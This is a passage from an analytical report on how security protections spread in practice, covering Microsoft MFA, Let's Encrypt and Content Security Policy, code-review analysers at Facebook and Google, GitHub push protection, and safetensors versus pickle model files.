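The requirement reached customers that security defaults had missed, including large organisations with their own sign-in rules. Microsoft had to design the default so that few customers would want to turn it off, so it left out those with old or complicated systems. With a requirement, Microsoft could set a deadline and leave these customers to fix their systems. Some still needed longer, and *Enable multifactor authentication for your Azure tenant by October 1, 2025* says that administrators could postpone the Azure extension themselves.

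But the requirement for these sites applies to far fewer people than the defaults do. It protects the accounts that can do the most damage, but an ordinary employee whose organisation has declined the defaults may still sign in to email with only a password. So uptake across all users could stay near 41% even though every administrator uses MFA on these sites.

Microsoft is using both price and requirements to move people off weaker forms of MFA. It is making passkeys the default for business users from September 2026, at no extra cost (Microsoft, 2026). In February 2027 it will stop sending sign-in codes by text message and phone call, and organisations that still want them will have to pay a telecoms company. People who rely on those codes will have to register a passkey before they can sign in. Making MFA free did little for uptake in 2018, but this time the weaker option costs extra and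 the stronger one is the default.

Microsoft had imposed a much broader requirement on consumers in 2013. It gave holders of its personal accounts, used for services such as Outlook.com and Xbox, 60 days to add a second factor and then blocked them until they did. Staff feared that users would hate it, but Microsoft says that customer retention improved by more than 5% and account hacking fell by more than 80%, although other things may have changed in the same period. Microsoft could impose this requirement because it set the rules for consumer accounts, whereas business customers set their own. It also sets the rules for its own staff, and its *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 99.97% of their user and device combinations have phishing-resistant MFA.

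In each of these cases, the company that imposed the requirement controlled the sign-in page and could refuse entry to anyone who did not comply. An AI company that serves a model from its own computers has similar power over its customers. A developer that publishes a model for download can turn a protection on by default, but cannot lock out users who remove it.

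## Web encryption and Content Security Policy: automatic against hand-configured protection

A protection for the web spreads only when millions of separate operators adopt it, because no company controls the world's websites the way GitHub controls its sign-in page. HTTPS and Content Security Policy (CSP) are useful to compare because the same operators decide on both. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so that nobody in between can read or alter the page. A CSP is a list, sent with a page, of the scripts (small programs inside the page) that the browser may run. Both protect a site's visitors more directly than its operator. Nearly all web traffic now uses HTTPS, but only about a fifth of sites have a CSP, and most of those policies do little to stop hostile scripts.

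### Getting a certificate by hand

To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a web address. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, describe how operators got one before 2015. An operator first had to choose among products that were hard to compare. The five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single address. The operator then generated a secret key, wrote a formal request, proved control of the address, waited (sometimes for days) and edited the web server's settings to use the new certificate. The certificate expired after about a year, and the operator had to repeat the process.

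In 2015, 55–70% of the pages people loaded in Google's Chrome browser were still unencrypted. Encryption slowed a modern site very little, so most of the difficulty was the price and setup of certificates. Price alone can't explain the low uptake, because an authority called StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, although it charged to cancel one. About 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them, and a 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

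Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, tested the difficulty of setting up HTTPS separately from the price of a certificate. They gave 28 students with security training two hours to set it up on Apache, the most common web server program. Seventeen had done it before, and the researchers provided a free practice certificate authority with a very simple web page. Even so, four students never got a valid setup, and only four earned an A on a standard test of how secure their settings were. The students visited an average of 60 websites looking for instructions. Fourteen entered the site's name incorrectly on the certificate request, so the certificate they received was not valid for their address.

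The researchers also interviewed seven security auditors, who said that administrators were short of time and that companies often did not expect to be attacked. Companies commonly justified weak settings by saying they had to support old browsers. The auditors thought this was usually an unexamined excuse, especially for internal sites, where the company knew exactly which browsers its staff used. Deployers' accounts of friction may therefore be a poor guide to how much there is.

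### How Let's Encrypt removed the work

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015. It charges nothing, and no person takes part in issuing a certificate. Its protocol, ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), sets out the messages between the authority and a program on the operator's server. To get a certificate for bakery.example, the two go through these steps:

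1. The program creates an account by registering a public key with Let's Encrypt.
2. It orders a certificate for bakery.example.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code and a choice of ways to prove control of the address.
4. The program usually puts the code in a file at an agreed place on the website.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. An outsider would not normally be able to put it there, so Let's Encrypt accepts it as proof of control.
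6. The program sends a certificate request, and Let's Encrypt returns the certificate.

The program renews a certificate by ordering another one. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people would put up with renewing by hand every quarter. Certbot, a popular free program for operators of individual servers, also edits the server's settings and undoes its changes if a test fails. By 2019, 2.2% of popular sites with a Let's Encrypt certificate had let it expire, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

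Aas and colleagues argue that the certificates had to be both free and automatic. Automation kept the cost of issuing each one low enough for a charity that spent about $3 million in 2018. Free certificates in turn made automation worthwhile, because an automated process that depends on payment fails when the credit card expires. Let's Encrypt removed both the price and the manual setup, whereas Microsoft had made its extra login check free but left administrators to set it up, with little effect.

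In *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (2019), Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues had 31 computer science students set up HTTPS twice, once by hand and once with Certbot, in random order. Twenty-eight succeeded with Certbot and 16 by hand, although they had three hours for the manual method and only two for Certbot. The weaker students gained the most. In a smaller study by Bernhard and colleagues, none of the first nine participants succeeded by hand and four did with Let's Encrypt, but in a second, more skilled group, three out of five succeeded with each method.

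### Who switched encryption on

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. The share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS had roughly doubled since 2015, to between 72% and 95% depending on the type of device.

Many website owners got HTTPS without doing anything, much as employees can be automatically enrolled in a savings plan. Around 200 hosting companies, which run websites for other people, had built Let's Encrypt into their services. They could afford to do this because they did not have to pay for each certificate. In a two-month sample, a plugin for cPanel, a control panel common among hosting companies, accounted for 49% of the domain names on new Let's Encrypt certificates, and Certbot for 11%. One hosting group, Unified Layer, had 34 million sites with these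 certificates, or 27% of the Let's Encrypt sites that the researchers could reach.

Let's Encrypt accounts for much less of the growth in encrypted browsing. It issued the certificates for only 3.6% of the new secure connections made by users of a test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites mostly bought their certificates elsewhere. Aas and colleagues also tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed popular throughout the period. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 in September 2015 to 20,000 in January 2019. Only 30,000 of the sites were using Let's Encrypt by then, so at least 11,000 of those that gained encryption used another certificate authority. The number is probably much higher, since many popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had switched from a competitor.

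Browser makers and search engines gave operators other reasons to adopt HTTPS. In 2014, Google started to give encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search results. Chrome, Firefox and other browsers, which used to show a reassuring symbol on encrypted pages, later began to mark unencrypted ones as insecure. Both changes benefited operators who adopted HTTPS by bringing them visitors who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. The changes overlapped with the growth of Let's Encrypt, so the adoption figures can't show how much each contributed. Warnings and search ranking may explain much of what large companies did, but they didn't make certificates easier to install, so automation is the better explanation for small sites whose owners could not have managed the setup.

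By the newest figures, HTTPS is close to universal. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its regular survey of millions of websites, reports that in 2025 HTTPS carried 98.8% of requests from mobile pages and 97.3% of mobile home pages. *Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026), a June 2026 survey of the million most popular sites, found that 80% of those that responded (658,038 of 819,002) redirected visitors from an unencrypted address to an encrypted one. This share is probably lower because some sites offer HTTPS without redirecting to it. Browsers now try HTTPS first, so most visitors to those sites get the encrypted version anyway.

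### Why each site needs its own policy

CSP is a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own script into someone else's page. For example, if a shop displays customer reviews without removing code from them, an attacker can post a review that contains a script. Every later visitor's browser runs it as though the shop had written it, and the script can copy whatever the visitor types. Weichselbaum's *CSP Is Dead, Long Live Strict CSP!* describes CSP as a second line of defence, which limits the damage when a site has failed to clean up such input.

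For every site, a certificate authority has to verify who controls the address, and a program can do that without knowing anything about the pages. But the right CSP depends on which scripts a page needs. A typical page may use scripts for advertising, visitor statistics, payments and videos, each from a different company, and some of those load further scripts from addresses the operator has never heard of. If the policy leaves out a script, the part of the page that needs it stops working.

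Older pages have a further problem because their scripts are often written directly into the page instead of kept in separate files. A policy that restricts scripts blocks these "inline" scripts by default, because injected scripts are often inline too.

Suppose the page for bakery.example has a short inline script that adds up the price of an order, and an attacker has posted a review containing another inline script that steals card numbers. The operator adds this policy:

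`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'`

The browser will now run only script files from the bakery's own address. It blocks the attacker's script, but it also blocks the bakery's, and customers see a total of zero. The operator searches for the error message and finds that one more setting makes it go away:

`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline'`

The order form works again, but the attack does too, because the browser can't tell the two inline scripts apart and runs both. The policy still blocks script files from other addresses, but the attacker doesn't need one. Moving the bakery's script into a separate file would be a better repair. This is easy for one script but slow for a site with thousands of pages written over fifteen years.

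### Policies that don't protect

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016) reports a study of how well real policies worked, by Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two other Google engineers. They searched about 100 billion pages from over a billion hostnames and found CSP on about 1.7 million hosts, or fewer than one in 500. An attacker who had found a place to inject a script could get around 94.72% of the distinct policies. That figure counts each policy once, however many sites used it.

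Operators who had avoided `'unsafe-inline'` were often still exposed. In *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, a talk at the HITB security conference, members of the team said that an attacker could get around 75.81% of policies because of the addresses those policies allowed. An operator who allows an address in order to use one script also trusts every other script at that address. A large file-hosting service may hold thousands of scripts, including old ones that will run whatever commands an attacker places in the page.

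*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive's stored copies to follow 10,000 highly ranked domains over several years. In CSP's report-only mode, the browser reports what the policy would have blocked but blocks nothing. Of 449 sites that tested a policy this way, 251 (56%) never went on to enforce one. Of 373 sites with address lists, 50 trusted at least one domain that an attacker could abuse, for instance because the operator had mistyped a name and anyone could register the misspelled version. Airbnb adopted CSP early and put a lot of work into it, but often had to switch off most of its effect for long periods.

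Operators' bad experiences also put them off the easy parts of CSP. One CSP setting controls which other sites may display a page inside their own, which prevents attackers from tricking visitors into clicking hidden buttons. It needs no list of scripts and rarely breaks anything. When Roth and colleagues contacted operators using an older, less reliable setting for this purpose, they found that many had tried CSP, given up, and never learned that it had a simple part. In *Content Security Policy*, Stock and Steffens (2021) quote one operator who called CSP "a complex beast" and had already struggled with the older setting. A developer who releases a simple safeguard and a difficult one under the same name could likewise lose users of the simple one.

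Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing address lists with a random code called a nonce. The server generates a new nonce each time it sends a page, and puts it in the policy and on each script that belongs there. An attacker cannot predict the nonce, so an injected script won't have it. Another setting, `'strict-dynamic'`, lets approved scripts load the other scripts they need, so the operator doesn't have to list them. The team described this as radically easier to deploy.

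Ten years later it is still uncommon. Helme found nonces in 24.7% of policies and `'strict-dynamic'` in 1.6%. The operator no longer has to keep a list, but someone still has to change the software that produces every page. A company with enough engineers can do this. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, cross-site scripting accounted for 30% of Google's payments to people who reported security flaws in 2018, but only 4.1% in 2023, after Google moved to CSP. Report URI, which Helme runs, sells tools for managing CSP. Google's other security work may also have contributed to the fall, and a smaller share of payments does not necessarily mean fewer flaws.

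### Nominal and effective uptake

Surveys usually measure CSP adoption by checking whether a site sends a policy. This gives nominal uptake, the share of deployers who have the protection in place. Effective uptake is the share for whom it works as intended. HTTP Archive found a policy on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Among the policies that restrict scripts, 92% contain `'unsafe-inline'`.

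The 92% somewhat overstates the problem, because modern browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when the policy also has a nonce. Some operators include both to keep the page working in old browsers. About 20% of the policies that restrict scripts have a nonce and 8% lack `'unsafe-inline'`, so at most 28% block injected inline scripts, leaving aside a less common method that identifies scripts by their contents. Even if every site with a CSP restricted scripts, only about 28% of 21.9%, or 6% of sites, would block injected inline scripts. The real figure is lower, because many policies don't restrict scripts at all. The most common policy only makes the browser load everything on the page over HTTPS.

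Helme gives a much lower figure for `'unsafe-inline'`, 46.8%, but this is a share of all policies, including those that place no limits on scripts. Such policies can avoid `'unsafe-inline'` and still offer no protection against injected scripts. He also found that 163,114 sites, about 20%, send an instruction to turn on a cross-site scripting filter that browsers have since removed, so the instruction has no effect.

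Defaults can raise adoption without adding much protection. HTTP Archive found a CSP on 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder and on nearly every LiveJournal blog, because these platforms add it for their customers. A platform that produces all of its customers' pages is well placed to write a strict policy, but it also has good reason to choose a loose one that never breaks a page.

HTTPS also has a gap between nominal and effective uptake, depending on what is counted. Tiefenau and colleagues cite a study by Manousis and colleagues in which only half of the domains that had obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate were using a valid one on the standard HTTPS connection. But operators tend to notice these failures, because an expired or mismatched certificate shows visitors a full-page warning and some of them complain. With CSP, operators learn that a policy is too strict when something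 on the page stops working, but they get no sign that it is too loose until an attack succeeds. Until then, the complaints they receive only give them reasons to relax the policy.

This difference also limits what the comparison can show about friction. HTTPS was easier to automate, but browsers also penalised sites without it, whereas no browser warns visitors that a site lacks a CSP. If browsers had done so, nominal uptake would probably have risen much faster, but many operators would have satisfied the browser with the bakery's second policy. To find out how many sites were protected, a surveyor would have to try injecting a harmless script and see whether the browser ran it. Similarly, an AI developer who counts how many customers have switched on a filter can't tell how many are protected without checking whether they have set it to block anything.

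## Code-checking tools at Facebook and Google: the same check at a different moment

Static analysis looks for faults in code without running it. Suppose a phone app looks up a user's profile photo and then measures its width. For a user with no photo, the lookup returns nothing and the app crashes. Testers will miss this if all their test accounts have photos, but a static analyser can detect from the code alone that the lookup can return nothing. It reports the fault, and a developer decides whether to fix it. A company can therefore run an analyser on all its code and get no protection if developers ignore its reports, much as a website can send a CSP that stops nothing.

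### Facebook's overnight list

Facebook came close to this with Infer, an analyser for its mobile apps and some of its server software. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that Infer at first checked all the Android app's code once a night. Infer's developers read the results and assigned 20–30 issues to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none of these, even though the developers had worked to get the false positive rate below what they thought was 20%.

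The team then moved Infer to code review, where colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Infer checked each change when an engineer submitted it and posted its findings as comments alongside the human reviewers' comments. Engineers now fixed more than 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its false positive rate were the same as before.

This surprised Infer's developers but not Facebook's engineers. They explained that a report about old code interrupts their current work, and that switching between problems takes time. During code review they are already thinking about the code. An overnight report may also go to the wrong person, because whoever wrote the faulty line may have left the company, while a comment on a new change usually reaches the person who caused the problem. Engineers also have to fit overnight reports in among their other work. According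 to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), warnings about code already in the shared version usually arrive as tasks, and one engineer can easily have hundreds waiting.

Showing Infer's findings during code review made them no more accurate, but it reduced the effort of acting on them. Infer's team aimed for results within 15–20 minutes, because a tool that took an hour could miss the review discussion.

### What else changed

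Facebook didn't run a controlled experiment, and the move changed which faults engineers saw as well as when they saw them. The overnight run covered all the app's code, including old faults, while the review comments normally covered only faults that the new change had introduced. Old code has already been through testing and use, so the faults that remain tend to matter less. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, call this the survivor effect. Google's developers considered 74% of the issues real problems when the warning appeared as they tried to build a program, but only 21% when the issue was in code already added to the shared version. Facebook's engineers may have ignored the overnight list partly because the faults on it mattered less.

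In code review, a colleague who has to approve the change can also see Infer's comment and ask the author to deal with it, so some of the rise may come from social pressure. The small number of overnight reports is less of a worry, because at a 70% fix rate engineers would have fixed 14–21 of them.

Lists of findings can work when it is somebody's job to read them. Zoncolan, another Facebook analyser, looks for security and privacy faults in the website's code. It sends some findings to code review and keeps a full list for security engineers. Staff acted on about 80% of its findings, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Infer's 70% because "acting" could mean that a security engineer opened a task for another team. Over six months, the review checks prevented 211 severe faults and the list revealed another 122.

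### Google's false-positive rule

Google had already tried putting warnings in code review, and it wasn't enough. A small team made three attempts to get engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser for the Java programming language. In 2006 it posted the results of a nightly run on a web page, but few engineers visited it. The team then picked out the most important issues by hand and filed bug reports. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings described real faults that weren't worth fixing.

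Finally, the team posted the warnings as code review comments. Google dropped this system in 2011, when it replaced its review software. The warnings came at a good time, but developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because too many were useless to them. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so people working on the same code saw different results.

Tricorder, Google's later system, also comments during code review, but its team judges warnings by what developers do about them. Sadowski and colleagues call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. This definition includes a correct warning that the developer doesn't understand, but excludes a mistaken one that prompts the developer to improve the code.

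One check, for example, warned when code passed too many values to a function that fills blanks in a line of text. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was wrong because the number of values matched the number of blanks. The check was right every time, because these developers had marked the blanks with symbols that the function did not recognise. The team rewrote the warning to say that the function accepts only `%s`, and the complaints stopped.

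By this definition, Infer's false positive rate fell from nearly 100% to under 30% when Facebook moved the tool to code review, even though its reports were no more accurate.

Google allows a code review check up to 10% effective false positives. Sadowski chose the limit "somewhat arbitrarily", although it matches the cutoff for similar systems at other companies. To enforce the limit, the Tricorder team compares how often people click "Not useful" and "Please fix" on a check's warnings. If the ratio goes above 10%, the team switches the check off until its author improves it. In early 2018, people clicked "Not useful" 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, a ratio of about 5%. But developers who ignore a warning click neither button, so the clicks probably understate the rate of effective false positives.

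Facebook accepts a higher rate of ignored warnings when the faults are serious. Infer's rate of up to 30% would break Google's rule if Google counted every ignored warning. A later Infer check looks for errors caused by parts of a program running at the same time. Engineers fixed only about half of the faults it reported, but they said they valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down.

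Google is stricter about checks that stop a program from being built. These must never block correct code. Before turning one on, the team that runs these checks prepares a fix for every piece of existing Google code that the check would flag, and sends it to the code's owners for approval. Of the developers surveyed about these fixes, 2% responded negatively. Google's team does most of the repairs itself, whereas Snowflake's customers had to repair their own old software to meet its MFA requirement.

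False positives are only one reason developers ignore analysers. Sadowski and colleagues list six, based on earlier research that includes a 2013 interview study by Johnson and colleagues:

- The tool is slow or separate from the developer's normal work.
- The warning doesn't lead to a clear action.
- Developers don't trust the results, for example because of false positives.
- The fault is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice.
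- The repair is too expensive or risky.
- Developers don't understand the warning.

Some practitioners do find false positives overwhelming. *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI‐augmented security pipelines* quotes one of 89 surveyed users of automated security tests, who put the false-positive rate at 80%. It also quotes the complaint that nobody reports the faults a tool misses. Google's rule has the same weakness, since developers can click "Not useful" on a bad warning but have no button to report a missing one. A team that relies on such feedback will tend to make its tool warn less often, even when it should be catching more faults.

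### GitHub: blocking secrets at upload

Programs often use a password or key, known as a secret, to sign in to other services. Developers sometimes leave secrets in their code by accident, and anyone can copy one from a public project. GitHub's push protection scans code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it recognises a secret.

Before the upload, the developer only has to remove the secret from the code, but after a leak someone has to cancel it, issue a new one and update the programs that use it. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023) estimates that the feature had prevented 17,000 potential leaks and saved over 95,000 hours of this work, more than five hours per leak.

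GitHub offered push protection to paying customers from April 2022 and made it free for public projects in May 2023, but it was opt-in. From August 2023, individual developers could turn it on for their own uploads to any public project. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that it would be on by default for these uploads, though developers could turn it off. *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* (2024) announced the same default for new public projects owned by individuals, but not for existing projects or those owned by organisations.

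In 2025 GitHub reported that the default had blocked millions of secrets, over a hundred times the earlier 17,000 in a similar length of time. But the earlier figure came from a much smaller group of paying customers, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the default on the same people. The figures also don't show how many developers turned the protection off.

Many secrets still leak. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, which sells a competing tool, reports 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits (sets of changes that developers save) grew by about 43%, so leaks per commit fell by about 6%. Changes in GitGuardian's detection methods could also explain a drop this small.

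Secrets still leak partly because GitHub chose to block only those it could identify with few false positives, such as keys with a distinctive format. Passwords for MySQL, a common database program, have no standard format, and *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (GitGuardian, 2025) found that push protection had no effect on leaks of them. Generic secrets like these made up 58% of the leaks GitGuardian detected. The share is this high partly because the keys that GitHub blocks never reach the public code that GitGuardian scans.

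### How often developers override a block

A developer can override a GitHub block by giving a reason, such as that the secret is only for testing, is a false positive, or will be fixed later. This may make organisations more likely to keep the protection on, since an annoyed developer can get past one block without turning it off. By contrast, administrators who want to turn off one of Microsoft's security defaults must turn off all of them. GitHub shows administrators the override rate for each type of secret in their own organisation, but does not appear to publish a site-wide rate.

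The closest substitute is a year of records from a similar tool at an unnamed American software company. Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) analysed them in *Why secret detection tools are not enough* and found that developers overrode 51.4% of warnings. Developers removed the secret in 26.2% of cases and abandoned the upload or the work in the other 22.4%. GitHub's override rate could be much lower if this company's tool flagged more harmless text than GitHub's does.

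The researchers also surveyed 113 developers who had overridden a warning in the previous week. Half said the warning was a false positive or concerned a secret that was already in the code, but 36% said they had uploaded a real secret. Some had since removed it or planned to, while 14% of all respondents intended to leave it, often because it wasn't for a live product or protected nothing important. If these answers are typical, nearly a fifth of all warnings ended with a real secret in the company's code, at least for a while, and a perfectly accurate tool would not have prevented this.

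Complying was also harder than overriding. Developers who removed a secret made an average of 6.6 upload attempts after the first warning, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time override. The company's system keeps every saved version, so deleting a secret from the latest one isn't enough. Rahman and colleagues suggest scanning when developers save or write the code, when a secret is easier to remove.

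They also recommend a second check, which the company already had, for wrongly overridden warnings. GitHub added such an option in September 2026. Its *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes a rule that stops a proposed change from joining a project until developers have resolved every alert about a secret in it. Administrators have to turn the rule on and can exempt chosen developers.

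*GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GitHub extended push protection to passwords, using an AI model to detect them. According to *GitHub’s model for secret detection* (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026), the model cut the median scan time by 86%, which matters because developers have to wait for the check. Blocking passwords should make push protection stronger, but passwords are harder to recognise than keys with a fixed format. If false positives become common, developers may start overriding blocks without reading them. Repeated approval prompts in AI coding tools carry the same risk.

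## Safetensors and pickle: a safer file format for AI models

GitHub's push protection has to distinguish secrets from harmless text, and developers override it when they think it is wrong. A file format can avoid this problem by leaving no room for anything harmful. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing AI models, released such a format, safetensors, in September 2022. The company wanted it to replace pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, because loading a pickle file can run hidden code. Most popular new models come without pickle files, but many older ones still have them.

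### How loading a model can run hidden code

A trained model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and arranged in tables called tensors. Pickle became the usual way to save weights because it can store almost anything in a running Python program. A pickle file holds a list of steps for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. When a user loads the file, Python carries out the steps in order, and a step can call nearly any function in the user's installed software.

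The file for a model that recognises birds might contain steps that create tables, fill them with numbers and connect them into a network. If an attacker has added a step that copies the user's saved passwords, Python carries out that step too. This happens before the user has given the model any pictures, and the model may work normally afterwards. According to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), the danger has been publicly known since 2011, and researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal login details or give an outsider control of the computer.

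The publisher of a model chooses its file format, but the people who download the model bear most of the risk. Honest publishers therefore gain little from switching to a safer format, and dishonest publishers have reason to avoid one.

### A format that holds only numbers

A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each table's name, the type of numbers in it and where they are in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory without calling any function that the file's creator chose, so the creator can't hide a step in the file that runs during loading.

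Safetensors is less flexible than pickle. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) points out that it cannot store a model's architecture (the plan of how the network combines its weights) or the state of an unfinished training run. Leaving out the architecture hardly matters if it is a common one, because the user's software already includes it. A developer who invents a new architecture has to publish the code for it separately. Anyone who runs that code has to trust it, although ordinary code is easier to inspect than a pickle file.

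Safetensors also saves users time. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, safetensors files load around 100 times faster than pickle files on an ordinary processor. EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission the audit, had an interest in promoting the format, but other developers noticed the speed too. For a user with a standard model, the alignment tax on this protection is close to zero or even negative.

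Hugging Face introduced the format in stages. Its transformers library, which many developers use to save and load models, first began loading a safetensors file instead of a pickle file when both were present. The security company Trail of Bits audited the format in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. Hugging Face then waited until enough users had software that could read the new format before making it the default for saving. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.35.0* announced that change, which took effect in November 2023. Developers who kept the default settings then published safer files, which most users could already open.

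### Conversions prepared for the owner

The new default did not change models already on the site, so Hugging Face built an online tool to convert them for their owners. Anyone can enter the address of a public model's repository, the folder in which its owner publishes it. The tool makes a safetensors copy of the weights and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept, reject or ignore. Many owners therefore received proposals they had not asked for.

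*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and had last changed in 2024. By August 2024, 418 commits had added safetensors files to them. Of these commits, 95.7% accepted a conversion from Hugging Face's tool, so hardly any owners of old models had converted them on their own.

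About 400 of the repositories, or 39%, gained a safetensors file in this way. The true share among old models is probably lower because the researchers' sampling counted accepting a conversion as a change, so a repository untouched since 2021 qualified if its owner accepted one in 2024. Nearly a third of the 418 commits came on 27 March 2024. Casey and colleagues found no firm explanation but suspected a new version of the tool. A few people accepting conversions in bulk would also produce such a spike.

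The tool's wider record is less encouraging. Across 35,094 repositories, owners had accepted only 13.9% of its proposals when the researchers checked, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. Owners accepted 93% of the proposals that Hugging Face's own staff had made.

Casey and colleagues suggest that owners may not have trusted the tool or the format. In the 27 proposals with at least two human comments, a common concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some developers reported files that crashed or would not load, and one said the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the refined version. To check, an owner had to run both versions and compare the results, which takes much longer than clicking a button.

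But 27 discussions are too few to account for tens of thousands of unanswered proposals. Many owners may have stopped looking after their models, particularly students and researchers who had uploaded one for a single project. The tool left owners with almost no work to do, but they still had to approve the conversion. Hugging Face runs the site, so it could have made conversion opt-out by adding the new file unless the owner objected. That would have reached abandoned models too, but it would also have published some faulty conversions that nobody had checked.

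Some developers wanted the new format for reasons other than security. When someone asked what the point of safetensors was, one developer played down the precaution and answered that "Safetensors are loaded much faster into WebUI", a program for running models. Casey and colleagues took this as a sign that developers outside Hugging Face worried less about the threat than its staff did. A single comment is weak evidence for that, but it shows how speed can attract a user to a safer format even if they don't care about security.

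Accepting a conversion did not remove the old pickle file, and 98.7% of the repositories that had converted kept it. Keeping it makes sense because older software may not be able to read anything else. However, users whose software loads the pickle file still run any code in it, so, as with Content Security Policy, nominal uptake can exceed effective uptake. If the owner later updates the model in only one of the two files, users will also get different results depending on which file they load.

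### New models changed and old ones stayed

Kellas and colleagues tracked the formats of popular models over about two years, counting every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month, whatever its age. Of the 16,661 such repositories in March 2025, 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% held models in no other format. (The paper also counts 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the total.) The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

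People downloaded pickle-only models over 400 million times a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but this figure doesn't measure how many people loaded the pickle file, because recent versions of the transformers library normally load the safetensors file.

A later count gives a much lower figure. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories that, like those in the earlier count, had more than 1,000 downloads a month, but were created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files.

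The 44.9% figure for pickle use covers popular models of every age, while the 9.3% figure covers only new ones, so the difference between them does not measure how far pickle use fell overall. Suppose a site has 1,000 popular models, 45% of them with pickle files, and developers add another 1,000, of which 9% have pickle files. The share for the whole site is then 27%, although nobody has converted any old models.

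The two studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, while Qin and colleagues checked whether suspected files used pickle. This difference explains little of the gap, because the check ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected files.

Together, the studies suggest that new models adopted safetensors while old ones stayed as they were. A default that applies when a developer saves a model would produce this pattern, because someone publishing a new model gets safetensors without thinking about it, whereas the owner of an old one has to go back and change it. Casey and colleagues' timeline fits this account. Until November 2023, nearly all the safetensors files in their sample came from the conversion tool, and most of the few that developers added in other ways came later, after the default had changed.

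The low figure among new models is also partly due to GGUF, a format designed for speed that has no known way of running code on loading. Developers often release large language models in GGUF, and these models make up a larger share of what people publish than they used to. But 9.3% may overstate how many new models depend on pickle for their weights. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of well-known language models that included an extra pickle file just to record the training settings.

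*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that safetensors was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site by April 2026. Version 5 of the company's transformers library may also have removed the option to save a model as a pickle file, according to a software developer's blog post, *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026). The removal reportedly broke the export feature of LlamaFactory, a popular program for adapting language models, because it still tried to set the option. The fix took a few lines of code.

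### PyTorch restricts what a file can do

A safer format does not protect people who load older pickle files. PyTorch, the main library for building AI models, loads these files with its `torch.load` function, which has had a restricted mode called `weights_only` since late 2022. This mode lets a file call only functions on a short approved list, chiefly those needed to rebuild tables of numbers. At first, users had to turn it on.

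PyTorch gave users about six months' notice before making restricted loading the default. Version 2.4, released in July 2024, began warning them of the change, as the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change*. PyTorch made the change in version 2.6, released in January 2025, and noted that it would break some existing programs (PyTorch, 2025).

Files that contain only ordinary weights load as before, but a file that contains a whole model, including its architecture, now produces an error. The user can turn the restriction off by adding `weights_only=False`, which lets the file call any function again. For some files, the user can instead approve the missing functions one at a time, using the error message as a guide. This is much safer, but it takes longer and the user has to decide whether each function is harmless, so someone who only wants the model to run will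 be tempted to turn the restriction off.

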